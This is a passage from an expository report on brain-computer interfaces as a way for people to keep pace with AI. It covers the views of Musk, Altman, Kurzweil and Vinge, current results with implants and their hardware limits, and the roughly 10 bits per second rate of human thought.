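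In 1993 Vinge proposed a looser kind of group: a team on a computer network, treated as a "combination organism", with software designed to keep it focused. Vinge (2005) said that humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, which technology could draw on step by step. But by 2010 he had pointed out that such networks contain only a few billion people, while the machines on them have much more room to grow.

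### Keeping pace with AI

Musk presents symbiosis with AI as Neuralink's long-term goal. According to Axios, he also wants to spread intelligence more widely, so that governments and large corporations do not monopolise it in purely digital form. He assumes that very capable AI will exist and is proposing how people should respond to it.

McConaghy takes the same view and adds a deadline, saying in 2024 that superintelligence might be three to ten years away. He argues that because computer chips improve exponentially and brains do not, people have to connect to chips to benefit from the same growth. He also thinks a fast connection would make the co-processor safer, because its user could correct it continually, much as human ratings help to train a chatbot. He thinks copying a whole brain into a computer is too far off to help.

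McConaghy sees two ways to get interfaces to millions of people soon enough. The first, which Neuralink is following, is to develop implants, seek approval from regulators, and later persuade healthy people to want them. The second is to start with headsets that require no surgery and find a use that makes them popular, such as silent messaging. Customers would then demand faster connections, and some would eventually accept implants. Rutt doubted that people would wear something on their faces to send slow messages when they already had phones. He thought a new device would have to be about five times better. McConaghy agreed that it would need a large advantage but did not know which use would provide it.

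Connecting a brain to a chip doesn't make the brain improve as fast as the chip. If the chip doubles in power every two years and the brain stays the same, the brain does a smaller and smaller share of the thinking. To keep up in the long run, people would probably have to replace the biological brain, as Chalmers argued in *Mind Uploading* (2014).

Kurzweil is more optimistic about merging with machines. R&D World reports his forecast that intelligence will expand a millionfold by 2045. That is about twenty doublings, or roughly one a year from 2026, although there is no agreed scale for measuring them. Vinge listed Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, as an example of a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years. A gradual transition would give people more time to adopt enhancements but could still depend mostly on progress in AI.

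Altman wants people and AI to merge to avoid a conflict. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that two species would fight if each wanted to be dominant. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and thought it had already begun, since phones and social media influence what people do and feel. The merger might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Either way, he expected people to create superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first.

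Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. It describes its mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents interfaces as a more natural way for anyone to interact with AI. These aims go beyond treating patients, but neither company promises that people will match superintelligence.

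Merge Labs is exploring ultrasound, which can reach several centimetres into the brain, together with proteins that would make nerve cell activity easier to detect. Core Memory reports that no existing gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough, and that treating one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company is thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), and that would be too late if McConaghy's deadline is right.

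Vinge's later talks also gave amplification a more modest role. In 2005 he suggested that amplification might help researchers keep up as a runaway approached, and so give them some control over the runaway even if events didn't slow down. In 2010 he thought people with near-term enhancements could keep up with the early stages of a runaway, but wrote that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs".

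### Kitamura's comparison with brain tissue

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) examines how long three enhancements could keep people competitive with AI: a brain-computer interface, a brain organoid, and a hybrid of both. A brain organoid is a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which surgeons would integrate with the user's brain.

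Kitamura judged them by how much information they could process, whether they threatened the user's sense of identity, and whether the user's decisions would still be their own.

| Option | Processing capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural brain | Limited | None | Limited |
| Interface | Unlimited | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Unlimited | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
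| Hybrid | Unlimited | Controlled | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" means unlimited given sufficiently advanced engineering and enough resources. Kitamura did not measure any of these properties in people. The interface has no identity risk in the model because the only risk included is from added tissue, which the model assumes will rise with the size of the organoid.

The result for consent follows from another assumption, that any processing which directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. However much a machine calculates, the brain can only exchange as much information with it as the brain can process. This puts a fixed limit on how many decisions the user can genuinely make. An organoid raises the limit because, in the model, it is part of the user's brain.

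Kitamura then assumes that AI improves exponentially. Once it overtakes the natural brain, any of the three enhancements can keep the user competitive for a while. Eventually AI passes the limit for interfaces, and only organoids and hybrids can still keep up. For example, if AI ability doubled every year and the limit were eight times natural human ability, interfaces alone would keep people competitive for three years after AI matched the natural brain, or about ten years if the limit were a thousand times.

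Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone are not enough and that a hybrid offers the best balance, because it can match an organoid's processing capacity with less added tissue. But the hybrid escapes the consent limit only if its organoid keeps growing, so its risk to identity would keep growing too. Kitamura acknowledges that the model also leaves out how quickly people could develop these technologies. Its conclusion about interfaces applies to users who insist on making their own decisions. Those who let the machine decide could use all of its processing power, but it would then be hard to say that the people were keeping pace.

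### Starting an explosion without advanced AI

Most supporters of brain-computer interfaces expect advanced AI to arrive anyway, so their case does not depend on enhanced people being able to start an intelligence explosion. The next table shows what each supporter has argued.

| Who | Main claim | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Help | Interfaces restore abilities to patients |
| OpenAI and Merge Labs | Help | Interfaces extend people's abilities and connect them with AI |
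| Sotala and Valpola | Help | Joined minds share knowledge and cooperate better |
| Musk and McConaghy | Keeping pace | Fast connections stop AI from leaving people behind |
| Altman | Keeping pace | A merger prevents conflict with superhuman AI |
| Kurzweil | Keeping pace | People merge with increasingly powerful machines |
| Kitamura | Keeping pace, for a time | Interfaces reach a limit that added brain tissue can raise |
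| Vinge | Starting an explosion | Amplification leads to superhuman intelligence, perhaps sooner than AI |

*Research direction* supports part of Vinge's claim, because its method is meant to work without the technology needed to create artificial general intelligence. In *We have to Upgrade*, one participant argued that market forces could speed up development because interfaces are useful to many people and could be profitable. Another could imagine radical enhancement within 30 years, but thought superintelligence would almost always have to come first.

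Interface developers already rely on AI. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the neuroscience and engineering behind Merge Labs' devices and to interpret the noisy signals the devices record. An explosion could still start with enhanced people, because software can decode brain signals without being able to do research. But if building good interfaces requires AI that can do much of the neuroscience, that AI might be able to improve itself before anyone has used it to improve a brain.

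## What can brain-computer interfaces do now?

Brain-computer interfaces can restore much of paralysed people's ability to type, speak and use a computer. In a few tasks, users perform almost as well as able-bodied people, and Neuralink claims that its best user moves a cursor better than most able-bodied people do. Nearly all the evidence comes from patients, often one or two per study, and companies have announced many of the newest results without a peer-reviewed paper.

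### Moving a cursor

Researchers often test cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up, the user moves the cursor to it and clicks, and then another lights up. The score is an information rate, the amount of information passed through a channel per second:

Bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. In a grid of 30 by 30, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so a user who makes one a second without mistakes scores 9.8 bits per second. Subtracting the wrong selections prevents anyone from scoring well by clicking at random.

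Able-bodied people typically score 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Neuralink figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced that one participant had reached 11.32 with its implant, which would mean about 69 correct selections a minute on the 30 by 30 grid. The previous record was 10.39, according to Łysoń's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). Neuralink says the new score exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people, but ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has checked this independently. Practice also affects scores, and one of Neuralink's engineers has reached about 17 with an ordinary mouse.

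Peer-reviewed scores are lower. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.9 bits per second for one man with electrodes in the brain area that controls speech. Laboratories use different grids and give users different amounts of practice, so the gap between 2.9 and 11.32 doesn't show how much better one device is than another.

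Paradromics, a company in Texas, claims a much higher rate, based on tests in two sheep. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* puts it at more than 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rates in human trials of Neuralink's device and of BrainGate, a long-running academic programme. A poster by Paradromics (2026) shows that the sheep averaged 202 and 230 bits per second nine to ten months after surgery. Software worked out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The result shows that the hardware can capture a lot of information, but it doesn't show that a person could send commands at that rate, because the sheep were not controlling anything.

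Cursor control has also become less work for the user. Brain signals drift from day to day, so a decoder gradually loses accuracy and the user must recalibrate it. Neuralink trained a new model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, and says that for some of them calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company moved a model from one participant to another and left 99 per cent of it unchanged. The model still worked better than the second participant's existing decoder. Each user's data can therefore improve the device for the next user, in a small feedback loop that improves the software but not the person.

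### Speech and typing

A speech interface records activity in the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and larynx while the user tries to talk. In the system Card and colleagues tested, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the user is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely word sequence from a 125,000-word vocabulary.

The table compares the main results. People normally converse at about 160 words a minute.

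| Result | People | Method | Words per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 1 | Attempted speech | 62 | 23.8 per cent of words |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 1 | Attempted speech | 78 | About 25 per cent of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Attempted speech, with sound | 31 | Under 1 per cent of words |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Attempted speech, silent | 50 | 3.5 per cent of words |
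| Neuralink, 2026 | 1 | Attempted speech | 75 | 5.8 per cent of words |
| BrainGate, 2021 | 1 | Imagined handwriting | 18 | About 6 per cent of characters |
| BrainGate, 2026 | 2 | Attempted typing | Up to 22 | 1.6 per cent of words, for the faster user |

The best evidence for everyday use comes from Card and colleagues. Their participant was a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He used 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words, averaging 56 a minute. Carers spent about 20 minutes a day connecting the equipment, which has wires passing through the skin. He could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help.

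In free conversation, the system got 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. These results are consistent with high accuracy for single words, because one wrong word is enough to make a sentence wrong. If the system gets 96.5 per cent of words right and the errors are independent, it will get 59 per cent of 15-word sentences completely right.

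Neuralink's result is faster but much less certain. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the result comes from one participant's first week, the company plans to enrol about six people, and no peer-reviewed paper has appeared. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, adds that 75 words a minute could be a peak or an average, and that the company has not said whether it chose the sentences in advance.

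Typing is slower than speech but could suit people who want to write privately. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude and colleagues, 2026), two paralysed people attempted the finger movements for a standard keyboard. After calibration with as few as 30 sentences, one of them reached 110 characters a minute. The other reached 47 characters a minute with 81 per cent accuracy, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the earlier handwriting study, the participant wrote 90 characters a minute, compared with about 115 for able-bodied people of his age typing on a smartphone. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, the company says some of its users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

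All these users were trying to move. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a decoder could work from words that people only imagined saying, in four participants with ALS or a stroke. The error rates were between 26 and 54 per cent with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the decoder did much worse when participants thought freely instead of imagining a given sentence. It also picked up some words that participants had not meant to share, so the researchers added an imagined password that switched the decoder on. Inner speech might be less tiring than attempted speech, but a device that reads it still reads one word after another rather than the ideas behind the words.

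### Sending signals into the brain

Devices that write to the brain are much less advanced. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher, Downey and colleagues (2021) worked with one paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain's movement area. When the robotic hand touched something, other electrodes stimulated his brain's touch area, and he felt the contact as if it were in his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. On the clinical test they used, anything under five seconds is considered normal.

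Artificial vision is even cruder. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman for six months. Stimulating the cortex made her see points of light, and she learned to recognise some letters and the edges of objects.

The strongest results have come from implants in the eye, where much of the visual system still works. Science Corporation makes a chip with 378 pixels that surgeons place under the retina. Glasses with a camera project an infrared image onto the chip, which stimulates the remaining cells. In a trial reported by Holz and colleagues in 2025, 38 people with severe macular degeneration received the chip. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read at least two more lines on an eye chart. Their central vision had been almost useless before the implant, and it remained far below normal afterwards. The optic nerve has about a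 million fibres, so 378 pixels cannot replace the information the nerve usually carries.

### Memory prostheses

Memory devices come closest to improving thought itself. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of one in people with epilepsy. Doctors looking for the source of the patients' seizures had already implanted electrodes in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories.

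Each patient saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how cells in one part of the hippocampus (CA3) influenced cells in the next (CA1), and built a model of the patterns that led to successful memories. On later trials, while the patient looked at the image, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted. Short-term memory improved by 37 per cent over the patients' own baseline, and memory after a longer delay by 35 per cent.

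The same group's next study was less encouraging. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) used fixed stimulation patterns meant to help 14 epilepsy patients remember particular categories of image, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in only 22 per cent of patient-category combinations, and some of those changes were declines. Nearly all the improvement was in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

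Other researchers have tried to stimulate the brain at the right moment instead of reproducing a pattern. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) stimulated the temporal cortex of 25 epilepsy patients whenever their brain activity suggested they were about to fail to learn a word, and recall improved by 15 per cent. Kahana, Ezzyat and colleagues (2023) reported a 19 per cent improvement in eight people with traumatic brain injuries. These devices help the brain store what the patient is already looking at or reading.

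No implant has yet raised a healthy person above normal ability. Researchers have hardly tested this, because brain surgery is too risky to offer to people who do not need it. The closest evidence comes from stimulation through the scalp. Grover, Wen and colleagues (2022) gave healthy people aged 65 to 88 a weak alternating current for 20 minutes on each of four days. Their memory for word lists improved more than that of people given sham stimulation, and the benefit lasted at least a month. The gains were largest in people who started with lower cognitive scores, so the treatment may have reversed some of the effects of ageing. The study did not show that young, healthy adults can gain abilities that people do not normally have.

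### The devices and their trials

Neuralink's implant is about the size of a coin. According to Fortune, a surgical robot inserts dozens of threads, each thinner than a hair, which together carry more than 1,000 electrodes. The company implanted its first participant in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to run a pivotal trial, which could provide the main evidence for approval, in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant itself remains experimental, and the company has not said how many people will take part (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

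Other developers disturb the brain less but usually get a weaker signal. Synchron's device is a mesh tube that doctors guide through a blood vessel until it sits beside the brain's movement area, so they don't have to open the skull. Precision Neuroscience's device is a thin film that lies on the brain's surface. In 2025 the FDA cleared the film for up to 30 days of use, which suits monitoring during and after surgery but not a permanent interface.

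| Developer | Hardware | People who have received it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 1,000 electrodes on threads in the cortex | More than 30 by November 2026 |
| Synchron | 16 electrodes inside a vein | 10 in trials in Australia and the US by 2024 |
| Precision Neuroscience | 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface | 37 by April 2025, all temporarily |
| Paradromics | 421 electrodes in the cortex | 1 by May 2025, for a few minutes during other surgery |
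| Science Corporation | 378 pixels under the retina | 38 in the trial reported in 2025 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and partners, Shanghai | Electrodes on flexible threads in the cortex | 1 in March 2025 |
| Chinese Institute for Brain Research, Beijing | 128 electrodes on the membrane around the brain | 3 by March 2025 |

The FDA approved a long-term speech trial for Paradromics in November 2025, starting with two participants. The first participant in a Shanghai trial, who had lost all four limbs in an electrical accident, learned to play chess and racing games on a computer within weeks.

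Ultrasound can record brain activity without electrodes, but it mostly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of nerve cells by seconds. Rabut, Norman and colleagues (2024) recorded these changes while a man played a video game and a guitar. Part of his skull had been replaced with a material that lets ultrasound through. The method is useful for studying the brain, but the delay would be a serious drawback in a fast interface.

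### What limits the hardware

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so an implant with 1,000 electrodes has one electrode for every 86 million neurons. An electrode can distinguish individual neurons only within about a tenth of a millimetre, and some electrodes pick up several cells while others pick up none. Recording from more of the brain therefore requires more hardware inside it, and each addition does some damage.

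Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every electrode thread displaces brain tissue. The brain also surrounds the implant with scar tissue, which separates the electrodes from the neurons. Flexible threads reduce the damage but can move. In Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, most of the threads pulled back from the brain after surgery. The Debrief reports that the company changed its algorithm to compensate. After further changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag. The newly patented design would avoid inserting threads by laying lab-grown neurons on the cortex and letting them grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would then read the added neurons, and light would stimulate them.

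Implants can last for years. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one at home for about seven years without a major technical failure. That implant detected only simple signals, so its long life doesn't show that dense arrays inside the cortex will last as long.

Power and heat are another difficulty. Neuralink's implant takes 20,000 samples a second from each of 1,024 electrodes, at 10 bits a sample, which makes about 200 million bits a second. In 2024, when the company set a public challenge to compress this data, it said the implant's radio could send only about one million bits a second. The chip therefore has to extract the important features of the signal before transmitting. A million electrodes sampled the same way would produce about 200 billion bits a second, and processing that data would use power and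 warm the surrounding tissue.

The risks of surgery have been acceptable for severely paralysed volunteers. In *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System*, Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 people who had used implants for a combined 33 years. They counted 68 problems related to the device, six of them serious, but no infections inside the skull and no deaths or lasting disability due to the implant. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events related to its device. These are good results for such small groups, but a complication that affects one person in ten could still be absent from a group of 14. A healthy person would need a much lower risk to justify surgery, and a much greater benefit than faster control of a cursor.

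Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) asked how far physics would allow recording to go. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* considers the problem of recording every neuron in a mouse brain, about 75 million cells, a thousand times a second. The equipment should take up no more than about 1 per cent of the brain's volume and warm it by no more than about 2°C. Every existing method fell short by orders of magnitude:

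- Electrodes can each follow only a limited number of neurons, so the brain would need a very large number of them.
- Brain tissue scatters visible light, which blurs the image of anything deep below the surface.
- Magnetic resonance imaging depends on changes in water molecules that are too slow to follow single electrical pulses.
- Molecules that record activity inside each cell would avoid most of the wiring, but the enzymes they rely on work at irregular speeds.

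The paper suggests ways the task might be done, such as delivering very thin electrodes through blood vessels or placing tiny light detectors inside the tissue. Wireless devices scattered through the brain could send their data by infrared light or ultrasound, but only if their electronics became far more efficient. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and its central parts are further from the surface, so getting signals and heat out would be harder.

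### How quickly recording is improving

*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2022) showed in an updated review that progress has since been faster with optical methods. In 2021 one team imaged about a million neurons in a mouse, but the mouse had added genes that made its neurons light up when active, and the microscope took only about two images a second. Nobody can yet use the method for a human interface.

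Electrode counts in human implants have grown at a rate closer to the older trend. The 2006 device that Sotala and Valpola cited had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's 2024 implant has 1,024. The count doubled 3.4 times in 18 years, or once every 5.3 years.

Suppose a human implant can record 1,000 neurons in 2026, one per electrode, and that this number keeps doubling at a constant rate. It would take ten doublings to reach a million neurons, the minimum Sotala and Valpola thought necessary to join two brains, and 26.4 to reach all 86 billion neurons in the brain.

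| Time per doubling | A million neurons | All 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 2100 | 2221 |
| 5.3 years (human implants, 2006 to 2024) | 2079 | 2166 |
| 2 years (the pace of computer chips) | 2046 | 2079 |

The calculation assumes that no physical or medical limit interrupts the trend, which is optimistic given the problems with heat and tissue damage. It also covers only reading from neurons, and an interface that improved thinking would probably have to write to many neurons as well. But the older trends come from a period when few companies were working on the problem, and funding has since grown. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* reports that Neuralink is planning a device with three times the capability of its present one. If that meant three times the electrodes and the device reached patients in 2027,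 the doubling time since 2024 would be just under two years, though one new product isn't enough to establish a faster trend.

Brain-computer interfaces can also become more useful without more electrodes. The Stanford participant in 2023 and the man in the study by Card and colleagues each had 256. Her interface produced 62 words a minute with a word error rate of 23.8 per cent, while his produced 50 words a minute with an error rate of 3.5 per cent. Differences between the two people and the placement of their electrodes may explain part of the drop in errors, but better decoding software also contributed. Software can only recover information that the electrodes pick up, so it is more likely to perfect speech and cursor control than to give access to the rest of the brain.

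## Would a faster connection to computers be enough?

Suppose engineers solved the problems of electrodes, heat and surgery, and a computer could exchange data with the brain as fast as the user liked. This would make people much more capable only if the connection is what limits them now, as Musk believes. Measurements of how quickly people act and think suggest that the brain is the slower part.

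### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour and thought run at about 10 bits per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, count the choices a person makes and ignore variation that doesn't affect the result. Meister told The Transmitter that the measure is the number of binary decisions someone can make in a second.

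An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of information, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information without having to move quickly, to check whether slow fingers explained this result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One champion studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and solved it in about seven more seconds. If his hands had been the main limit, solving the cube should have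 taken much longer than studying it.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
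| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits per second is a rough average, and the result depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) points out that speech carries about 39 bits per second if they count the information in its sounds, but only about 13 if they count the information in its words. None of these activities comes close to the million bits per second that Musk hopes for. Neuralink's reported cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is already within the normal human range, so more electrodes may not make its best users much faster.

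The senses take in information far faster than people act. Zheng and Meister calculate that each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million such cells, so it can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. The retina compresses this signal before sending it to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about ten million bits per second for the retina's output, based on recordings from guinea pigs, which is still a million times the rate of behaviour.

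Zheng and Meister explain part of the gap by dividing the brain's work in two. The "outer brain" processes sights, sounds and movements, with many groups of cells working at once. The "inner brain" handles the few bits needed to decide what to do, and it seems to deal with one thing at a time. For example, people at a party follow one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. The inner brain may work this way because brains first evolved to steer animals, which can go in only one direction at a time. Nobody knows what in the brain's circuits imposes the limit.

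### What a faster output would save

Many people feel that they have far more going on in their minds than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do all of them at once. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same rate, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

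Research involves even less communication than this limit allows. Suppose a scientist works for six months on a 10,000-word paper. At 120 words a minute, typing the finished text takes 83 minutes. If she also types twenty times as many words in drafts, code and messages, that adds about 28 hours. She works roughly 1,000 hours over the six months, so an implant that put her words on the screen instantly would save about 3 per cent of her time. She spends most of the remaining time deciding what to write and finding out whether it is true.

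People can make good decisions at a low information rate. Ten bits are enough to choose one option out of 1,024, and the right choice of experiment could be worth years of work. An implant that helped people choose better could therefore raise their intelligence without raising their information rate. Zheng and Meister's estimate is evidence against faster communication as a route to greater intelligence, but not against every kind of brain enhancement.

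### Replies to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which matter more for research than balance and walking do.

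In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics replies to Zheng and Meister. He argues that even if people decide slowly, an implant has to record in detail to find out what they have decided. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, although the plate holds only a few characters. He also thinks Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out much of what people value. In a game, for example, the player might throw a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for one bit, but a device that let a paralysed person send only "left" or "right" would take away the fun of playing.

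Zheng and Meister suggested that software that describes their surroundings aloud would help most blind people more than retinal implants, because recipients of earlier implants all remained legally blind. Angle replied that hearing a description is not the same as seeing, and Science Corporation's more recent trial supports continued work on retinal implants. These are good reasons to build better devices for patients, but not evidence that the devices would make anyone think faster. Angle himself writes that the low figures seem to upend the idea that input and output are what limit people.

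The evidence also has a gap. All the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so the brain could contain a faster stream of plans and ideas that never gets out. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, regards this as an open question but doubts that such a stream could be many times faster. Mammals' brains vary in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, possibly because they all control muscles that work at similar speeds. Thoughts that ran thousands of times faster than the body would need a kind of timing that the brain did not evolve to produce. This argument is indirect, and an experiment with a better implant could overturn it.

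Even if an implant picked up far more brain activity, much of it would be activity the user didn't want to communicate. A person may consider several words for the same place in a sentence, or prepare an action and then decide against it. Jiang argues that the user would still have to choose what to express, and that this choice would become the bottleneck as recording improved.

AI can speed up the process by predicting what the user wants. Suppose it drafts eight versions of a 300-word email and the user picks one. That choice conveys only three bits, and the email is finished far sooner than anyone could type it. But the AI has supplied nearly all the content, so the user's own thinking is no faster.

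Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get around the limit. That is hard to know while the limit's cause is unknown. Meister pointed out in the same article that the limit would be less puzzling if people could have a thousand thoughts at once. An implant that made this possible would be a major enhancement, but it would have to change how the brain thinks, which is much harder than carrying signals in and out.

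### Getting knowledge into the brain

Delivering information to the brain is also less of a difficulty than making sense of it. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed about 10 bits per second, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than four gigabytes. An implant that carried a million bits per second could deliver that amount in about nine hours.

Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that the retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them. Faster input would do little for learning unless the rest of the brain could process it as quickly. He argued that upgrading all the parts involved would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which would work just as well outside the skull.

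Bostrom also thought the medical risks would deter healthy people. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants had poorer verbal fluency, attention and memory than patients without them. This objection may weaken as surgery improves, and devices that stay outside the skull would largely avoid it. His point about the eyes would still apply even if implants were safe.

An implant could make the information people receive more useful without increasing the amount, but a read-only implant and a pair of glasses would do this just as well. For example, a device might detect that an engineer was about to need a formula and supply it before she thought to look it up. The brain could cope with this because it would require little data.

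Bostrom's third objection, as *SRG 4* summarises it, is that brains have no standard format for concepts, so nobody could simply copy an idea from one brain to another. The evidence is mixed. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, and their brain activity fitted a common pattern of concepts. But another study found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that others shared their own. An AI system trained on two people's brain activity might therefore be able to pass on the gist of an idea, which ordinary language already conveys, long before it could pass on the details.

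Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already put information from the internet into people's heads (*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). To do better than reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge to the user's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain represents any of these.

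People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a student would take about 14 hours to read a 200,000-word physics textbook. Suppose she needs 150 hours to master it. She spends the other 136 hours solving problems, finding her mistakes and working out how the new ideas relate to what she already knows. An implant that delivered the text instantly but left her to do the rest herself would save only about 9 per cent of her time.

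The best reply to the claim that scientists must decode thought first is that engineers might not have to understand the brain's format. The experiments with tongue stimulation showed that brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals. An AI system could also learn by trial and error which patterns of stimulation help a particular user understand something, much as developers have built language models without a complete theory of language.

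But learning to use a new signal takes practice, so even with the brain's adaptability, people wouldn't gain knowledge instantly. The AI system would also need detailed recordings of many people as they learned, and current implants reach only a tiny part of the brain. Jiang adds that physical skills depend on more than the brain. A skilled pianist has learned to control her own hands and correct errors by ear, so reproducing her brain activity in another person would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might shorten the practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

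Yudkowsky and Soares raise another difficulty for anyone who hopes that interfaces will arrive before advanced AI. If scientists began to work out how the brain represents knowledge, AI researchers might be able to use the partial answer before anyone had turned it into a working implant. This is speculative, but an idea would be easier to test in software than in a person's brain.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

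A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the time that this part takes now, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose that moving information between a person and a computer takes 10 per cent of the time spent on a task. An instant link would leave the other 90 per cent, so the task would go at most 1.11 times as fast. The shares in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

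| Share of time spent moving information | Speed-up if the link is ten times as fast | Speed-up if the link is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 25 per cent | 1.29 times | 1.33 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 5.26 times | 10 times |

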